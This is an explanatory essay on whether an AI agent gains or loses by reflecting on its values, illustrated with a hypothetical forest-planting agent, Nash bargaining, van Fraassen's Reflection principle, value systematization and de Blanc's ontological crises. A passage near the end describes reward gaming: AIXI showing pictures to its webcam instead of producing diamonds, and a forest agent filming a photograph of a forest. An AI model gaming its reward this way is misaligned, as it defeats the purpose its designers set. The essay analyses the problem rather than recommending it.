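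Reflection can also help an agent that cannot decide how to weigh two values against each other. After the fire, the forest agent was choosing between 10,000 spruces and 6,000 trees of fifteen species, and the choice depended on w. Suppose it looks more closely at how it could plant and finds that a nurse crop of birch would let it raise 10,500 trees of sixteen species. This beats both other options for any positive w. The paper proves that reflection has some chance of resolving a dilemma this way, but the proof assumes that the agent already gives some probability to finding such an option, so it does not show that this happens often. When it does happen, the agent's values are in little danger, because the agent can choose the better option without settling w.

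### Bargaining over a refined option

In the example that introduces the paper's bargaining result, an arborist and a baker both want the same rare orange. They could split it in half, but if they first consider why they want it, they find that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so each can have everything they wanted.

The model uses John Nash's solution to bargaining problems, which is the agreement that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over the payoffs they would get if the talks failed. Before reflection, the parties divide a single good. After reflection, they see that it has two parts, which they can divide separately. The theorem assumes that the parties start in symmetrical positions, and that each party benefits from having more of either part, but benefits less from each further increase. It also assumes that a party's total payoff is a weighted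 sum over the two parts, that the refinement reflection principle holds, and that the parties might turn out to weight the two parts differently. Under these assumptions, both parties can expect a higher payoff after reflection.

Suppose the forest agent is dividing the valley with the villagers downstream, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. If a share x of any kind of land is worth √x, an even split gives each side about 0.71. On reflection, they find that the agent puts 80% of its weight on the slopes and 20% on the valley floor, while the villagers do the reverse. Nash's solution now gives the agent about 94% of the slopes and the villagers about 94% of the valley floor, and each side gets about 0.82. The gain from reflection grows with the difference between their weights, and would be zero if the weights were the same.

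However, the proof relies on the claim that neither party's payoff under Nash's solution can fall when new agreements become possible, which is not always true. Suppose that two parties can get 0.8 each, or 1 for one and 0 for the other, or any mixture of these agreements, and that both get 0 if they fail to agree. Nash's solution gives them 0.8 each. If a new agreement would give the second party 2 and the first party 0, and they can mix it with the others, the solution gives the second party 1 and the first party only 0.67. This problem does not arise in the valley example, and the theorem may still be correct in the setting it describes, but the claim cannot establish it.

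The paper has a similar result for zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. If one player refines an option, the best equilibrium of the new game has a positive total payoff on average. This excludes games like chess, in which refinement cannot create a common interest. The result also concerns only the total payoff, so the player who reflects may not gain.

### When to trust one's later judgment

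A change in values can satisfy the refinement reflection principle and still be worthless, because the principle only constrains averages. Suppose the forest agent does not care how the trees are arranged, so that blocks and mingled woods are both worth 12,000 to it. It "reflects" by tossing a coin to determine which arrangement it will come to value at 14,000 and which at 10,000. The average for each arrangement is still 12,000, so the principle is satisfied. Afterwards, the agent can choose a wood it values at 14,000, but by the values it had before the toss, that wood is worth 12,000 and the agent has gained nothing.

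The paper excludes such cases. It models changes that make an agent's existing commitments more precise, and it sets aside experiences that transform the agent's preferences. The agent therefore has to know which kind of change it is facing before it can rely on the theorem. Whether there is always a fact about which kind it is facing is a separate question.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a stricter principle for beliefs in 1984, which he called Reflection. If P is the agent's present probability and P_t is its probability at a later time t, then for any claim A,

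P(A | P_t(A) = x) = x

On the supposition that it will later be 80% sure of A, the agent should be 80% sure of A now. The coin toss fails the equivalent test for values, because even on the supposition that the coin will make it think an arrangement is worth 14,000, the agent does not think so now.

Van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, motivates the principle with a weather forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain in the evening. By his own procedures, the morning forecast will be below 20% whatever data come in overnight. His procedures are clearly flawed, since he is ignoring something he can already foresee.

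Van Fraassen extends the idea to values with the example of Pierino, a boy who considers one block worth three marbles but knows that in a year he will consider one marble worth three blocks. Someone could buy three marbles from him now for one block and sell them back next year for nine, leaving him eight blocks poorer. The forest agent could lose money in a similar way if it knew its w was about to fall and still traded on its values at the time. Maher rejects a similar argument about bets. Someone who foresees the second bet will refuse the first, so foreseeing a bad change of mind does not by itself make a person exploitable. Van Fraassen no longer relies on betting arguments either, though he still finds them useful as illustrations.

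#### Drugs and Sirens

Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors onto the rocks. He knows that while he listens, he will believe that steering for the rocks leads to peace and happiness. The Reflection principle seems to require him to believe this already. Instead, he has himself tied to the mast so that he cannot act on a judgment he expects to be wrong.

Christensen's *Clever bookies and coherent beliefs* (1991) criticises Reflection with the example of a drug that makes people 99% sure they can fly by flapping their arms. If you know that you are about to take it, you should not conclude that you can probably fly. In an example of Maher's, a drug will make you certain how a coin is going to land, and you are equally likely to become certain of heads or tails. You can then bet on the toss, winning $1 if you are right and losing $2 if you are wrong. You do better not to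 bet, because the bet has an even chance of winning and so loses 50 cents on average. But if you trusted your later certainty, you would expect to win $1 by taking the drug and betting.

Maher concludes that rationality does not always require Reflection. He suggests that an agent regards a change in its probabilities as learning exactly when the change satisfies Reflection. This depends on how the change relates to the truth, whatever its cause. If a benevolent genie would make the coin land the way the drug made you believe, taking the drug would be a way of learning the outcome. Talking to a persuasive friend would not be, if you thought he had no idea how the coin would land. Maher also argues that under suitable conditions it is irrational to bring about a change that violates Reflection. On this view, the forest agent can reasonably predict that slanted reports would change its mind,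 but it should not seek them out. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, likewise takes Reflection to be about favourable changes, and adds a backward-looking principle for unfavourable ones.

Van Fraassen defends Reflection in two ways. Ulysses under the spell of the song may not be forming opinions of his own, any more than someone who repeats what a torturer dictates, and in that case Reflection does not apply. If Ulysses will still be in control of himself, he should commit himself now to changing his mind only for good reasons. If he does, he has no reason to expect the mistake. Van Fraassen illustrates this with a scientist who discovers that a dietary deficiency causes belief in materialism, and that his own diet will be deficient for the next five years. The scientist should answer that, now that he has been warned, he will take care not to change his mind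 irrationally.

This second defence depends on how well the warning works. The forest agent might resolve to give less weight to the logging firm's reports, but not if it cannot tell which reports are slanted. Van Fraassen grants that if the influence is too strong to resist, the case falls under his first defence. He also allows that he and his critics may disagree only about what to call rational. On either view, the advice for an agent deciding whether to reflect is much the same. It should distrust a judgment formed under an influence that it expects to distort its thinking.

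#### Trusting a later judgment in part

An agent will often think that its later judgment is better than a coin toss but less than perfect. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, works out how far it should then trust itself. An agent should satisfy Reflection if it is certain that its later evidence will be true and that it will respond to that evidence by the standard rule for updating probabilities. Otherwise, it should correct for the error it expects:

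P(A | P_t(A) = r) = r − D

Here D is the amount by which the agent expects a later probability of r to overstate what its evidence will support. In Briggs's example, you are 90% sure that your magician friend Persi knows how a coin has landed, and you will believe whatever he tells you. If he is only guessing, he is right half the time. So your current probability of heads, given that you will become certain of heads, should be 95%, and D is 0.05.

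The same correction works for values if one can treat a later valuation as more or less accurate. Suppose the forest agent is 90% sure that thinking about the arrangement of its trees will show what it really values, and 10% sure that it will only produce an arbitrary liking. The wood it will later value at 14,000 is now worth 0.9 × 14,000 + 0.1 × 12,000, or 13,800, so reflection is worth 1,800 to it instead of 2,000.

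Another of Briggs's examples comes closer to reflection on values. You are unsure whether God exists and are thinking of studying at William James University, where the professors hold that people may choose what to believe. You are 90% sure that you would come to believe in God there. If the university would spoil your judgment, your likely conversion is no evidence about God. If it would teach you to notice a kind of evidence you now miss, you should already take your likely conversion seriously. If you think it would do some of each, you should discount your later belief without ignoring it.

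### The forest agent works out the odds

Suppose the forest agent is unsure whether it cares about the number of trees or the variety of species. It gives probability p, which is at least 0.5, to caring about number and 1 − p to caring about variety. The policy that suits its real goal is worth 100 and the other is worth 0. If it acts now, it plants to increase the number of trees, with an expected value of 100p.

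Alternatively, it can reflect at a cost of 5, which settles the question. But with probability d, reflection replaces its goal with something that is worth 0 by either of its candidate goals, such as building fences for their own sake. Reflection is then worth 100(1 − d) − 5, so it pays only if

100(1 − d) − 5 > 100p, or d < 0.95 − p

| Probability p of caring about numbers | Value of acting now | Value of reflecting if d = 0 | Reflection pays if d is below |
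|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 95 | 0.45 |
| 0.6 | 60 | 95 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 95 | 0.05 |
| 0.95 | 95 | 95 | never |
| 1 | 100 | 95 | never |

At p = 0.6, the agent should reflect even if it thinks there is a 30% chance of losing its goal. At p = 0.9, a 6% chance is enough to make reflection not worthwhile. An agent that is certain of its goal should not reflect, because it would lose 5 and risk its goal without learning anything.

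Higher stakes do not make the agent much more willing to take the risk. If the right policy is worth V and reflection lowers the payoff by c, the agent should reflect only if d < 1 − p − c/V. As V grows, c/V shrinks toward zero, but d, the probability that reflection corrupts the agent's goal, must still be below 1 − p, the probability that its current best guess about that goal is wrong.

The fences count as 0 in the calculation because they are worth nothing by the goals the agent might have now. An agent that scored the result by whatever goal it ended up with would count the fences as a success, so it would expect 95 from reflection however high d was, and would reflect whenever p was below 0.95. The hedonistic agent described by Everitt and colleagues makes the same mistake.

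### What the calculation leaves out

A corrupted agent may do worse than waste the valley. If it used its drones and budget to clear the forest, the result might be worth −900 by the agent's present goals. In that case, the agent should reflect only if d is below (95 − 100p)/1,000, which is 0.035 at p = 0.6 and 0.005 at p = 0.9. Whether the agent should reflect can therefore depend more on how bad the worst result would be than on how unsure it is of its goal.

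Often the agent can also compromise. Suppose it could plant a wood that was worth 70 whichever goal it had. At p = 0.6, acting now would be worth 70 instead of 60, so reflection would be worthwhile only if d were below 0.25, instead of 0.35. Compromises make reflection less valuable because they reduce the loss from being wrong about the goal, even if the agent never finds out what the goal is.

The example also assumes that the agent can compare success under the two goals on one scale, since it values success at 100 under either. If success were worth 1,000 under the variety goal and 100 under the numbers goal, the agent would plant for variety even at p = 0.9, since 0.1 × 1,000 is more than 0.9 × 100. But the goals themselves don't determine how much success under one is worth relative to success under the other.

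Reflection may not settle the question. If it identifies the agent's goal correctly 80% of the time, whichever goal that is, and does not corrupt the goal, then at p = 0.6 the agent expects 75 after paying for reflection, compared with 60 without it. However, reflection is now worthwhile only if d is below about 0.19. At p = 0.9, the same reflection is worthless even if it is free and safe, because an agent whose reflection pointed to variety would still be about 69% sure that it cared about numbers, and would plant for numbers anyway.

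An agent can also reflect a little at a time. Suppose that its prospects are worth V so far, and another round would add G to them, cost c, and carry a probability h of corrupting its goal. If corruption is worth 0, another round pays only if

(1 − h)G > c + hV

With G = 5, c = 1 and h = 0.05, the left side is 4.75. The right side is 4 when V is 60, so the agent should continue, and 5 when V is 80, so it should stop. In the model with fixed costs, the agent stops because the gains shrink. Here it can have a reason to stop even if the gains stay the same, because the better it understands its goal, the more it loses if the goal is corrupted.

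Delay also lowers the limit on d. If the agent misses the planting season while it reflects and the best policy falls in value from 100 to 90, then at p = 0.6 the limit falls from 0.35 to about 0.28. The example also treats the choice of policy as final. If the agent could plant a few acres now and replant later, it would lose less by acting on a mistaken goal, and might learn something about what it wants by seeing how the trees turn out.

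Finally, the agent has to estimate d. An average estimate is enough, because the value of reflection falls in proportion to d. If the agent thinks d is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.5, it can use 0.275, and at p = 0.6 it should reflect. It is less clear where the agent could get this estimate. It can't reflect and then check how sure it is of the result, because an agent that had come to love fences could be just as sure that it had found its real goal.

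## Telling an insight from a loss of values

An agent that can't rely on how sure it feels after reflecting needs another way to tell whether it has corrected its values or lost them. If the forest agent came to want fences for their own sake, that would clearly be a loss. Suppose instead that it reflects for a year, ends up wanting an open valley with grazing deer and a few enormous oaks, and reports that this is what it had cared about all along. It may be right, or reflection may have changed its goal.

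### Idealized values as the standard

An agent's idealized values are what it would value after reflecting under ideal conditions, such as full information and ample time. Carlsmith uses the name idealizing subjectivism for the view that something is valuable for its own sake, relative to an agent, if and because the agent would want or endorse it after such reflection. Someone who believes in objective value could also expect a fully informed agent to want what is valuable, because the agent would see that it was valuable. An idealizing subjectivist thinks instead that the agent's wanting it makes it valuable for that agent.

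The view is attractive because it lets people be wrong about their values even if there are no objective moral facts. Carlsmith gives three examples. Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is really a simple, unconscious robot. Betty cares passionately about a political cause, but would drop it if she knew that she only wanted to impress a friend. Cindy wants to raise the average happiness of the population, but would switch to raising the total if she learned more about what her current view implies. Alfred has made an ordinary mistake about the facts. Betty and Cindy would have to reject something they now value for its own sake, and the idealization has to determine which of their attitudes they keep.

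If the forest agent had a clean goal, with U and a fixed w stored in one place, anyone could look up its values. People have no such place to look, and neither would a messy agent. Idealizing subjectivists hold that the values of such agents are whatever idealization produces, so they can't require idealization to leave those values unchanged. But a blow to the head or brainwashing might also give a confused person perfectly consistent values, and an idealizing subjectivist has to explain why those procedures don't count as ideal.

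### Circularity

A procedure might count as ideal because it gives the agent all the facts, leaving it nothing more to learn. Carlsmith finds this the most promising answer, but points out that nobody could know all the facts without becoming a very strange creature. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Its ideal world consists of light bouncing in complicated patterns off tiny machines that are probably not conscious. It hesitantly compares this to happiness and to abstract jazz. In the thought experiment, Carlsmith can create either that world or one full of happy puppies, whose appeal he already sees. He can't tell whether his enlarged self has found something precious or gone wrong.

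Facts also don't resolve conflicts between values. If the forest agent's current knowledge of the valley doesn't determine how many trees a species is worth, complete knowledge may not either.

The agent could instead use its present attitudes to choose the procedure, but if it is torn about its goals, it may be just as torn about how to resolve the conflict. It is also unclear why its opinions about reflection should have authority over its love of old trees, when both are attitudes it has. And it could be wrong about procedures too, for example by favouring one that quickly settles on a comforting falsehood.

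If the agent's idealized attitudes choose the procedure, the definition becomes circular, since the agent first has to be idealized in some way. Requiring that the agent endorse the procedure after going through it does not help much, because someone whom brainwashing has turned into a paperclip maximiser could look back on the brainwashing as a moment of insight. Adding supervisors makes it unclear where to stop. Suppose that what is valuable for Carlsmith is whatever ten copies of him would want after thinking for a thousand years. He sees no reason to stop at ten copies, or at a thousand years, when a larger panel might catch their mistakes.

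The forest agent faces this problem when it estimates d, the probability that reflection corrupts its goal, because it has to decide what counts as corruption. If it counts only changes that its ideal self would reject, it has to choose an ideal first. If it lets reflection define that ideal, d is zero by definition, and the agent could justify any amount of reflection to itself.

### Indeterminacy

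Equally good procedures may also lead to different values. An agent that learns the same things in a different order might end up with different values. If one copy of the forest agent read about birds first and another read about stored carbon first, they could still disagree about w after both had read everything.

This affects the calculation of whether reflection is worthwhile. The agent gave probability p to caring about the number of trees, which assumes there was already a fact about what it cared about. If half of the good procedures lead to number and half to variety, there may be no such fact. Reflection would then pick a goal for the agent rather than discover one, much as the coin toss picked an arrangement of trees, and the agent would gain little by its present values.

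An agent with no firm convictions has a fair reason to reflect even if it is unsure of all this, because it gains if the procedures agree and loses nothing if they don't. But an agent that already cares a great deal about the valley's old trees could lose that concern because of whichever procedure it happened to run. Some agents may therefore prefer a cautious kind of reflection that fills in the gaps in their values but leaves their convictions alone.

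Carlsmith thinks idealization can still be useful if it is indeterminate. The procedures might converge, and if they don't, they may still agree about a lot. He doubts that many of his possible ideal selves would devote their lives to eating bricks, so it would be a mistake for him to do so now. Likewise, if almost every good procedure would lead the forest agent to spare the oldest trees, it has a reason to spare them, even if it never finds out what w should be.

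### Passivity

Carlsmith's remaining problem would arise even if there were one ideal procedure with one result. If an agent believes it should do whatever it would do with full information, then once it has full information, it has to work out what it should do by asking what it would do. But what it would do is try to do what it should, so it is trying to copy a choice that nobody has made. Carlsmith concludes that at some point an agent has to choose without trying to match a standard, and he thinks such choices are necessary throughout reflection, not just at the end.

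A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed by the thought that his ideal self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend can refuse to become that person. What the friend would value after reflecting is only a fact about him, and he still has to decide what to do about it. Similarly, the forest agent might run a perfect simulation and learn that it would want an open valley after a year's reflection, but it would still have to decide whether to plant trees. Carlsmith suggests treating such hypothetical selves as advisers, whom one can trust to different degrees.

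He admits that he has not worked out how a choice of this kind differs from an arbitrary one. The agent may also listen only to advisers who agree with it. If it judges them by its present goal, as Häggström's paperclip maximiser would, it will rarely take advice it didn't already want.

### Three tests for a good change

An agent without a privileged ideal can still ask who endorses a change in its values, and when. It could use an advance test, as the definition of value drift does, and require its present self to endorse the change beforehand. It could use a hindsight test and ask whether its later self will endorse the change. Or it could use a step test and ask whether it endorsed each step as it took it, even if it would have rejected the final result at the start.

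All three tests have weaknesses. The advance test rules out any improvement that the agent can't yet appreciate. The hindsight test catches changes that people come to regret, but it lets through the brainwashed paperclip maximiser. The step test can let through a long series of small changes whose combined result is terrible. It also depends on how well the agent understands each step. The forest agent may agree with every slanted report that the logging firm feeds it. A stricter step test would also require that the agent was steering the process and could have slowed, stopped or reversed it. The forest agent would fail that version because it did not know that anyone was steering it.

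#### The believer

A woman who believes in God is thinking of taking a course on the history of her scriptures. She expects it to end her faith, as it ended the faith of several friends.

Whether she would approve of the course in advance depends on what her faith is. Suppose she wants to serve God if there is one. Losing her faith would then mean changing her mind about a fact, and her goal would no longer apply to anything. In *Value systematization*, a post on how an AI's values might become simpler, Ngo remarks that it would be bizarre to value doing what God wants without believing in any gods. She can approve of the course if she trusts it to lead her to the truth, although van Fraassen's principle suggests that she should then already have doubts. If she instead wants to remain faithful for its own sake, as some people want to remain faithful to a husband or wife, she would reject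 the course in advance even if she thought it was accurate.

She would probably be glad of her choice whether she took the course or stayed away, so either choice would pass the hindsight test. The course passes the step test if she weighs the arguments herself and her teachers don't bully her. She can also check some of the steps against something outside her own mind, such as the age of a manuscript.

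Carlsmith gives a similar example without that advantage. A novel turns most of its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. She can't call this a mistake about the facts, and after reading the novel she would think she had understood something. One sign of manipulation is that the method would have worked whatever its message was. But the novel may lack this sign, since it may work only because of what it says, and some ordinary attachments have it. Someone who loves her home town, for example, would probably have loved another town if she had grown up there.

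#### The nobleman

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise not to consent, even if he later asks her to, and tells her to regard the man who asks as a corrupted later self. His ideals do fade, and when he asks her to revoke the document, she refuses. Parfit approves of her refusal. He thinks a person's identity over time consists of psychological connections, which can weaken, so she made her promise to a self who no longer exists and cannot release her from it.

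The advance test counts this change as drift, which is why the young man took precautions. The middle-aged man sees nothing wrong with it. The step test is hard to apply here, because ideals may fade without any steps that anyone could endorse. The man might never have considered an argument against socialism, and only grown used to the prospect of owning land.

Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that Parfit uses one consequence of his theory and ignores another. If only the young self can release the wife from her promise, by the same reasoning the young self cannot bind the older one, yet he is giving away the older one's inheritance. The wife will also have changed over twenty years, so she may no longer be bound by what her younger self promised. But if the husband keeps many of his memories and character traits, he should keep some right to release her. Beck adds that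 if a change of ideals is like a death, she is a widow and can't give a wife's consent to anything.

This is mainly an argument about promises. The young man wants the peasants to have the land, and binding his later self serves that goal whether or not he is entitled to do it. But Beck's objection casts doubt on whether the earlier self's judgment should always take priority. If the older man is someone else, the younger one needs a reason to control him, and if they are the same man, he would normally be allowed to change his mind.

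#### The honest utilitarian

Value systematization is Ngo's term for an agent learning to treat its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader value. He compares it to physicists coming to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. Scientists balance a theory's simplicity against its fit to the data, while an agent systematizing its values balances simplicity against keeping the values it has, which Ngo calls conservatism. His clearest example is utilitarianism, whose adherents start from much the same moral intuitions as everyone else and come to care mainly about maximising welfare. Someone might begin by valuing honesty for its own sake, become a utilitarian, conclude that honesty is valuable only as a means, and start lying whenever that increases welfare.

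If asked in advance, this person might well have said that she wanted to find the principle behind her moral intuitions, but she would have said that she did not want to become a liar. The result of the advance test therefore depends on whether she is asked about the process or the outcome. Her change passes the step test because each simplification seemed reasonable, and it passes the hindsight test because she is happy with where she ended up.

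The comments on *Value systematization* contain a long dispute about cases like hers. One commenter argues that an agent that wants X, Y and Z for their own sake has no reason to start wanting W just because W would explain all three. It might plan with W to save effort, but it would occasionally check its plans against X, Y and Z. The commenter says people become utilitarians through drift, because they reason about large groups so often that they forget the broad value was a shortcut. A reply to the post compares a simple principle to a map of one's values. Someone who follows the map where it conflicts with their values will probably feel bad about it, because they still hold those values.

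Ngo replies that the original values are often too vague to keep. A person with several moral rules may have no settled view on what counts as lying, or on what to do when two rules conflict. She can keep the rules and leave these questions open, or answer them and change the rules. The commenter points out that people with conflicting rules still act, following whichever rule seems weightier. Ngo answers that this only shifts the vagueness to the rules' exact weights, which then determine the choice.

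Ngo and the commenter also disagree about a simpler case. A person wants a particular gear in a machine to keep turning. She learns how the machine works, realizes that she cares about whichever gear drives the piston, and would now accept a replacement for the original gear. Ngo counts this as a change in her values. The commenter says she has discovered what she already valued, which is possible only because people can't inspect their values directly.

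The dispute is hard to resolve because neither side can point to a record of what the person valued before. Lingering discomfort is some evidence that an old value has survived. If the utilitarian still squirms when she lies, she probably still cares about honesty, and her principle leaves something out. An agent that could rewrite itself might remove the discomfort along with the rule, which would destroy this evidence. Suppose the forest agent cares about birds, streams, old trees and fallen trunks, notices that most of these do better when there is more living wood, and adopts the volume of living wood as its only goal. It would then clear away the trunks without regret. Ngo thinks people should neither systematize their values fully nor preserve them all, and that finding the right balance would take a theory of cognition and morality that nobody has yet.

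### Changes that nobody can judge beforehand

The advance test assumes that the agent can picture the change well enough to judge it. The philosopher L. A. Paul has argued that people often can't. She calls an experience transformative if it changes a person fundamentally and permanently in ways that are hard to imagine beforehand. Ammann (2023), in *Premise one*, gives examples such as becoming a parent, living in a completely new culture and nearly dying.

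Cardiff University's *Choosing for changing selves I* concerns the same kind of choice. Someone's present values may favour staying childless, while the values she would have as a parent favour having the child, and it is unclear which should guide her. Pettigrew's proposal to average the utilities of different selves would require her to estimate what she would value as a parent. If Paul is right, she can't do this by imagining parenthood. She could ask parents, which would apply the hindsight test to other people. Most of them might be glad of their choice, but she couldn't tell from this whether they had gained an insight or simply become attached to their children.

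The philosopher Agnes Callard thinks people can rationally guide themselves toward values they do not yet have. She calls this process aspiration. Someone might want to appreciate fine cooking before she can taste what is good about it. Her reasons for learning rest on what Callard, in a passage Ammann quotes, calls an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp of some good". An aspirant can't endorse the result in advance, because she doesn't fully understand it, but she can endorse the direction and then each step. This answers part of Paul's problem. Still, a recruit to a cult may also begin with a sense that it has some value. The difference may be that the aspirant can stop whenever she likes, as the stricter step test requires.

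Ammann argues that changes in values are a normal part of human life. She distinguishes replacing a value, adding one, and refining one. Someone who becomes a vegetarian after changing her view of animals replaces a value. Someone refines her value of honesty if she first takes it to forbid false statements and later takes it to forbid misleading people with true ones as well. Ammann counts these as real changes only if the person could have changed differently. For example, a child's hatred of violence does not determine whether she grows up to be a pacifist or to believe that a strong state must keep the peace by force.

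Her main argument is that people have limited minds in an open-ended world, so they meet situations they have never considered and have to form new values to have any view of them. This seems right for people, but not for every agent. A forest agent with a fixed U can score a new species of tree introduced to the valley without any new values, since the species adds w like any other. One could object that people are like this too, and that a person who learns to love poetry has only found a new source of pleasure. Ammann answers that one can always invent a deeper, unchanging value to explain any change, so the explanation predicts nothing.

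She notes that standard expected utility theory treats any change of values as either undesirable or irrational. The theorems on value refinement discussed earlier allow for something in between, since an agent can expect to gain by making its values more precise. But they assume that the agent can estimate now how it will, on average, value each option afterwards. An agent facing a transformative experience may have no basis for such an estimate. It would have to decide without one, and staying as it is would also be a decision about which values to have.

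### Whether drift is a loss by definition

Some people who write about value drift would let it happen. They see values as habits of judging certain things to be good, which circumstances produced and other circumstances may replace. They think the wish to prevent this is mostly attachment and fear of change. They point out that most people would be troubled to see racists arrange their lives to stay racist whatever they learned, and they think people should be equally wary of doing this for values they happen to approve of.

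Their opponents consider drift a loss by definition, however slow, natural or hard to prevent it is, since successors with other goals will serve the present goals less well. They suspect that people who accept drift have persuaded themselves it is good because they can't avoid it, as people sometimes do with death.

The definition shows only that a future with changed values is worse by the present ones when everything else stays the same. The forest agent did well to accept an upgrade that lowered its w, because the upgrade also let it plant 20% more trees. The agent might also value its own continued development, in which case a successor that never changed would disappoint it. On the other hand, a contingent cause is a poor reason to give up a value, since every value has one, including a relaxed attitude to drift.

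The two sides also mean different things by "values". Those who call drift a loss often mean idealized values, the ones a person would hold after enough reflection. A good argument may change her opinion but leave her idealized values the same, and may help her understand them better. A cosmic ray that rewires her brain could change what she would conclude however long she reflected. In this sense of "values", a person can change her mind about almost everything without drifting. But she can lose her idealized values only if they were definite to begin with. If the order in which she reads two books determines where her reflection ends, then reading either one first is neither a discovery nor a loss by this standard, and she has to fall back on what she cares about now.

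How much drift matters also depends on what the agent controls. An ordinary person who stops caring about forests makes little difference to how many trees there are, but if the forest agent stops caring, nobody else in the valley will plant trees.

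## New world models that leave old goals undefined

An agent's goal can become undefined even if the agent never questions whether the goal is a good one. The forest agent might dig only to learn how a disease spreads among its aspens, and discover that all 4,000 stems share one root system, so that N is no longer defined. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis, using "ontology" to mean the model with which an agent predicts and evaluates the results of its actions. The agent's utility function assigns a number to each state of that model. When the agent adopts a better model, the old states may not appear in it, which leaves the utility function undefined. The agent has to resolve this before it can plan.

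His own example is an agent that learned classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. The agent defines temperature by how atoms move. In quantum physics, atoms are not clearly defined objects, and the agent's new model may not include them at all.

### Which agents face the crisis

An agent that never changes its model avoids the problem, but de Blanc points out that such an agent isn't very powerful. An agent whose goal concerns only its own sensory inputs also avoids it, because the inputs stay the same whatever the agent believes is causing them. For example, AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, tries to maximise the numbers it receives through a reward channel.

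De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people build an agent to change the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for that change. As Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* points out, AIXI could satisfy a request for images of diamonds by putting pictures in front of its webcam, without producing any diamonds. A forest agent built this way could meet its goal by pointing its cameras at a photograph of a forest.

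*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes an intermediate approach in which the designers describe the objects they care about and the agent looks for matches in whatever model it learns. The forest agent would have a description of a tree instead of a list of states. This helps as long as something in the new model fits the description, but an organism with 4,000 trunks could count as one tree or 4,000.

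### De Blanc's translation

De Blanc proposes a way to carry a utility function from an old model, O₀, into a new one, O₁. Both models have a finite number of states and must share the same possible actions and observations. When the agent acts, the model moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state, and the agent then receives an observation that depends on the new state.

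The method looks for a function φ that takes a state s of the new model and returns a probability for each state r of the old one. The new utility function is then

U₁(s) = Σ φ(r | s) × U₀(r)

where Σ adds up over the old states. Each new state gets the average score of the old states it corresponds to.

De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the labels of their states. φ should match the models exactly if they have the same structure, and almost exactly if their structures are nearly the same. He also constructs a function in the other direction, written φ⁻¹, though it may not be a true inverse. A good pair of functions would let either model simulate the other. For example, to predict the result of an action in O₁, one could translate the present state into O₀, take the action there, and translate the result back.

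The method chooses the pair that makes these roundabout predictions as accurate as possible. Let Tˣ be a model's table of probabilities for moving between states after action x, and let A be its table of probabilities for observations. The method minimises

Σₓ [D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, added up over all starting states. (De Blanc's printed formula has an extra φ⁻¹ or φ in the last two terms, which makes the tables the wrong size to multiply. The version here follows his description in words.)

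He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's program began with random values for φ and φ⁻¹ and kept adjusting them to lower the total. Different runs got stuck at different solutions, and the best of ten gave this φ:

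| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The old utility function gave 1 to the fourth square and 0 to the others. Its translation therefore gives 1 to the new fifth square and 0 to the others, so the agent should still stand at the right end, as one would expect.

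The roundabout prediction is less accurate in the middle of the corridor. Suppose the agent steps right from the new third square to the new fourth. φ places it with about equal probability on the old second and third squares, the step moves it to the old third or fourth, and φ⁻¹ translates the result back. This gives the correct square a probability of only 36%, and the right end 50%.

An agent that wanted to reach the right end loses nothing by this. But suppose its goal had been to stand on the old third square, which was both two steps from the left end and one step from the right end. In the new model those are different squares, the third and the fourth, and the translation scores the fourth at 1 and the third at about 0.5. If the agent had cared about being two steps from the left end, it would now walk one step too far, because its old utility function did not specify which distance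 mattered.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for finite models and takes too much computation for large ones. He leaves open what to do when the agent's sensors or motors change, or when the models are continuous or use time steps of different lengths. He suggests that it might be better to use a single model and give utilities to only some of its states, but the agent would then need a way to generalise from those states to the rest.

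### Goals with no counterpart in the new model

De Blanc expects the old and new models to resemble each other because both describe the same reality. Tegmark (2014), in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, considers discoveries that leave part of the old model with no counterpart in the new one. Omohundro and Bostrom claim that an agent has incentives both to improve its model of the world and to keep its goal, and Tegmark argues that these incentives conflict. Suppose people program an AI to maximise the number of humans whose souls go to heaven. It starts by encouraging compassion and church attendance, but when it reaches a complete scientific understanding of human consciousness, it finds that there are no souls. Tegmark thinks any goal stated in today's concepts, such as maximising the meaningfulness of human life, could become undefined in the same way.

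In one sense this AI has kept its goal, because its utility function has not changed. But the function gives every outcome without souls the same score, so it can't guide the AI in the world the AI believes it lives in. If the AI thinks there is one chance in a million that souls exist, only that chance can make one action better than another. It would then go on promoting church attendance because of a hypothesis it considers almost certainly false.

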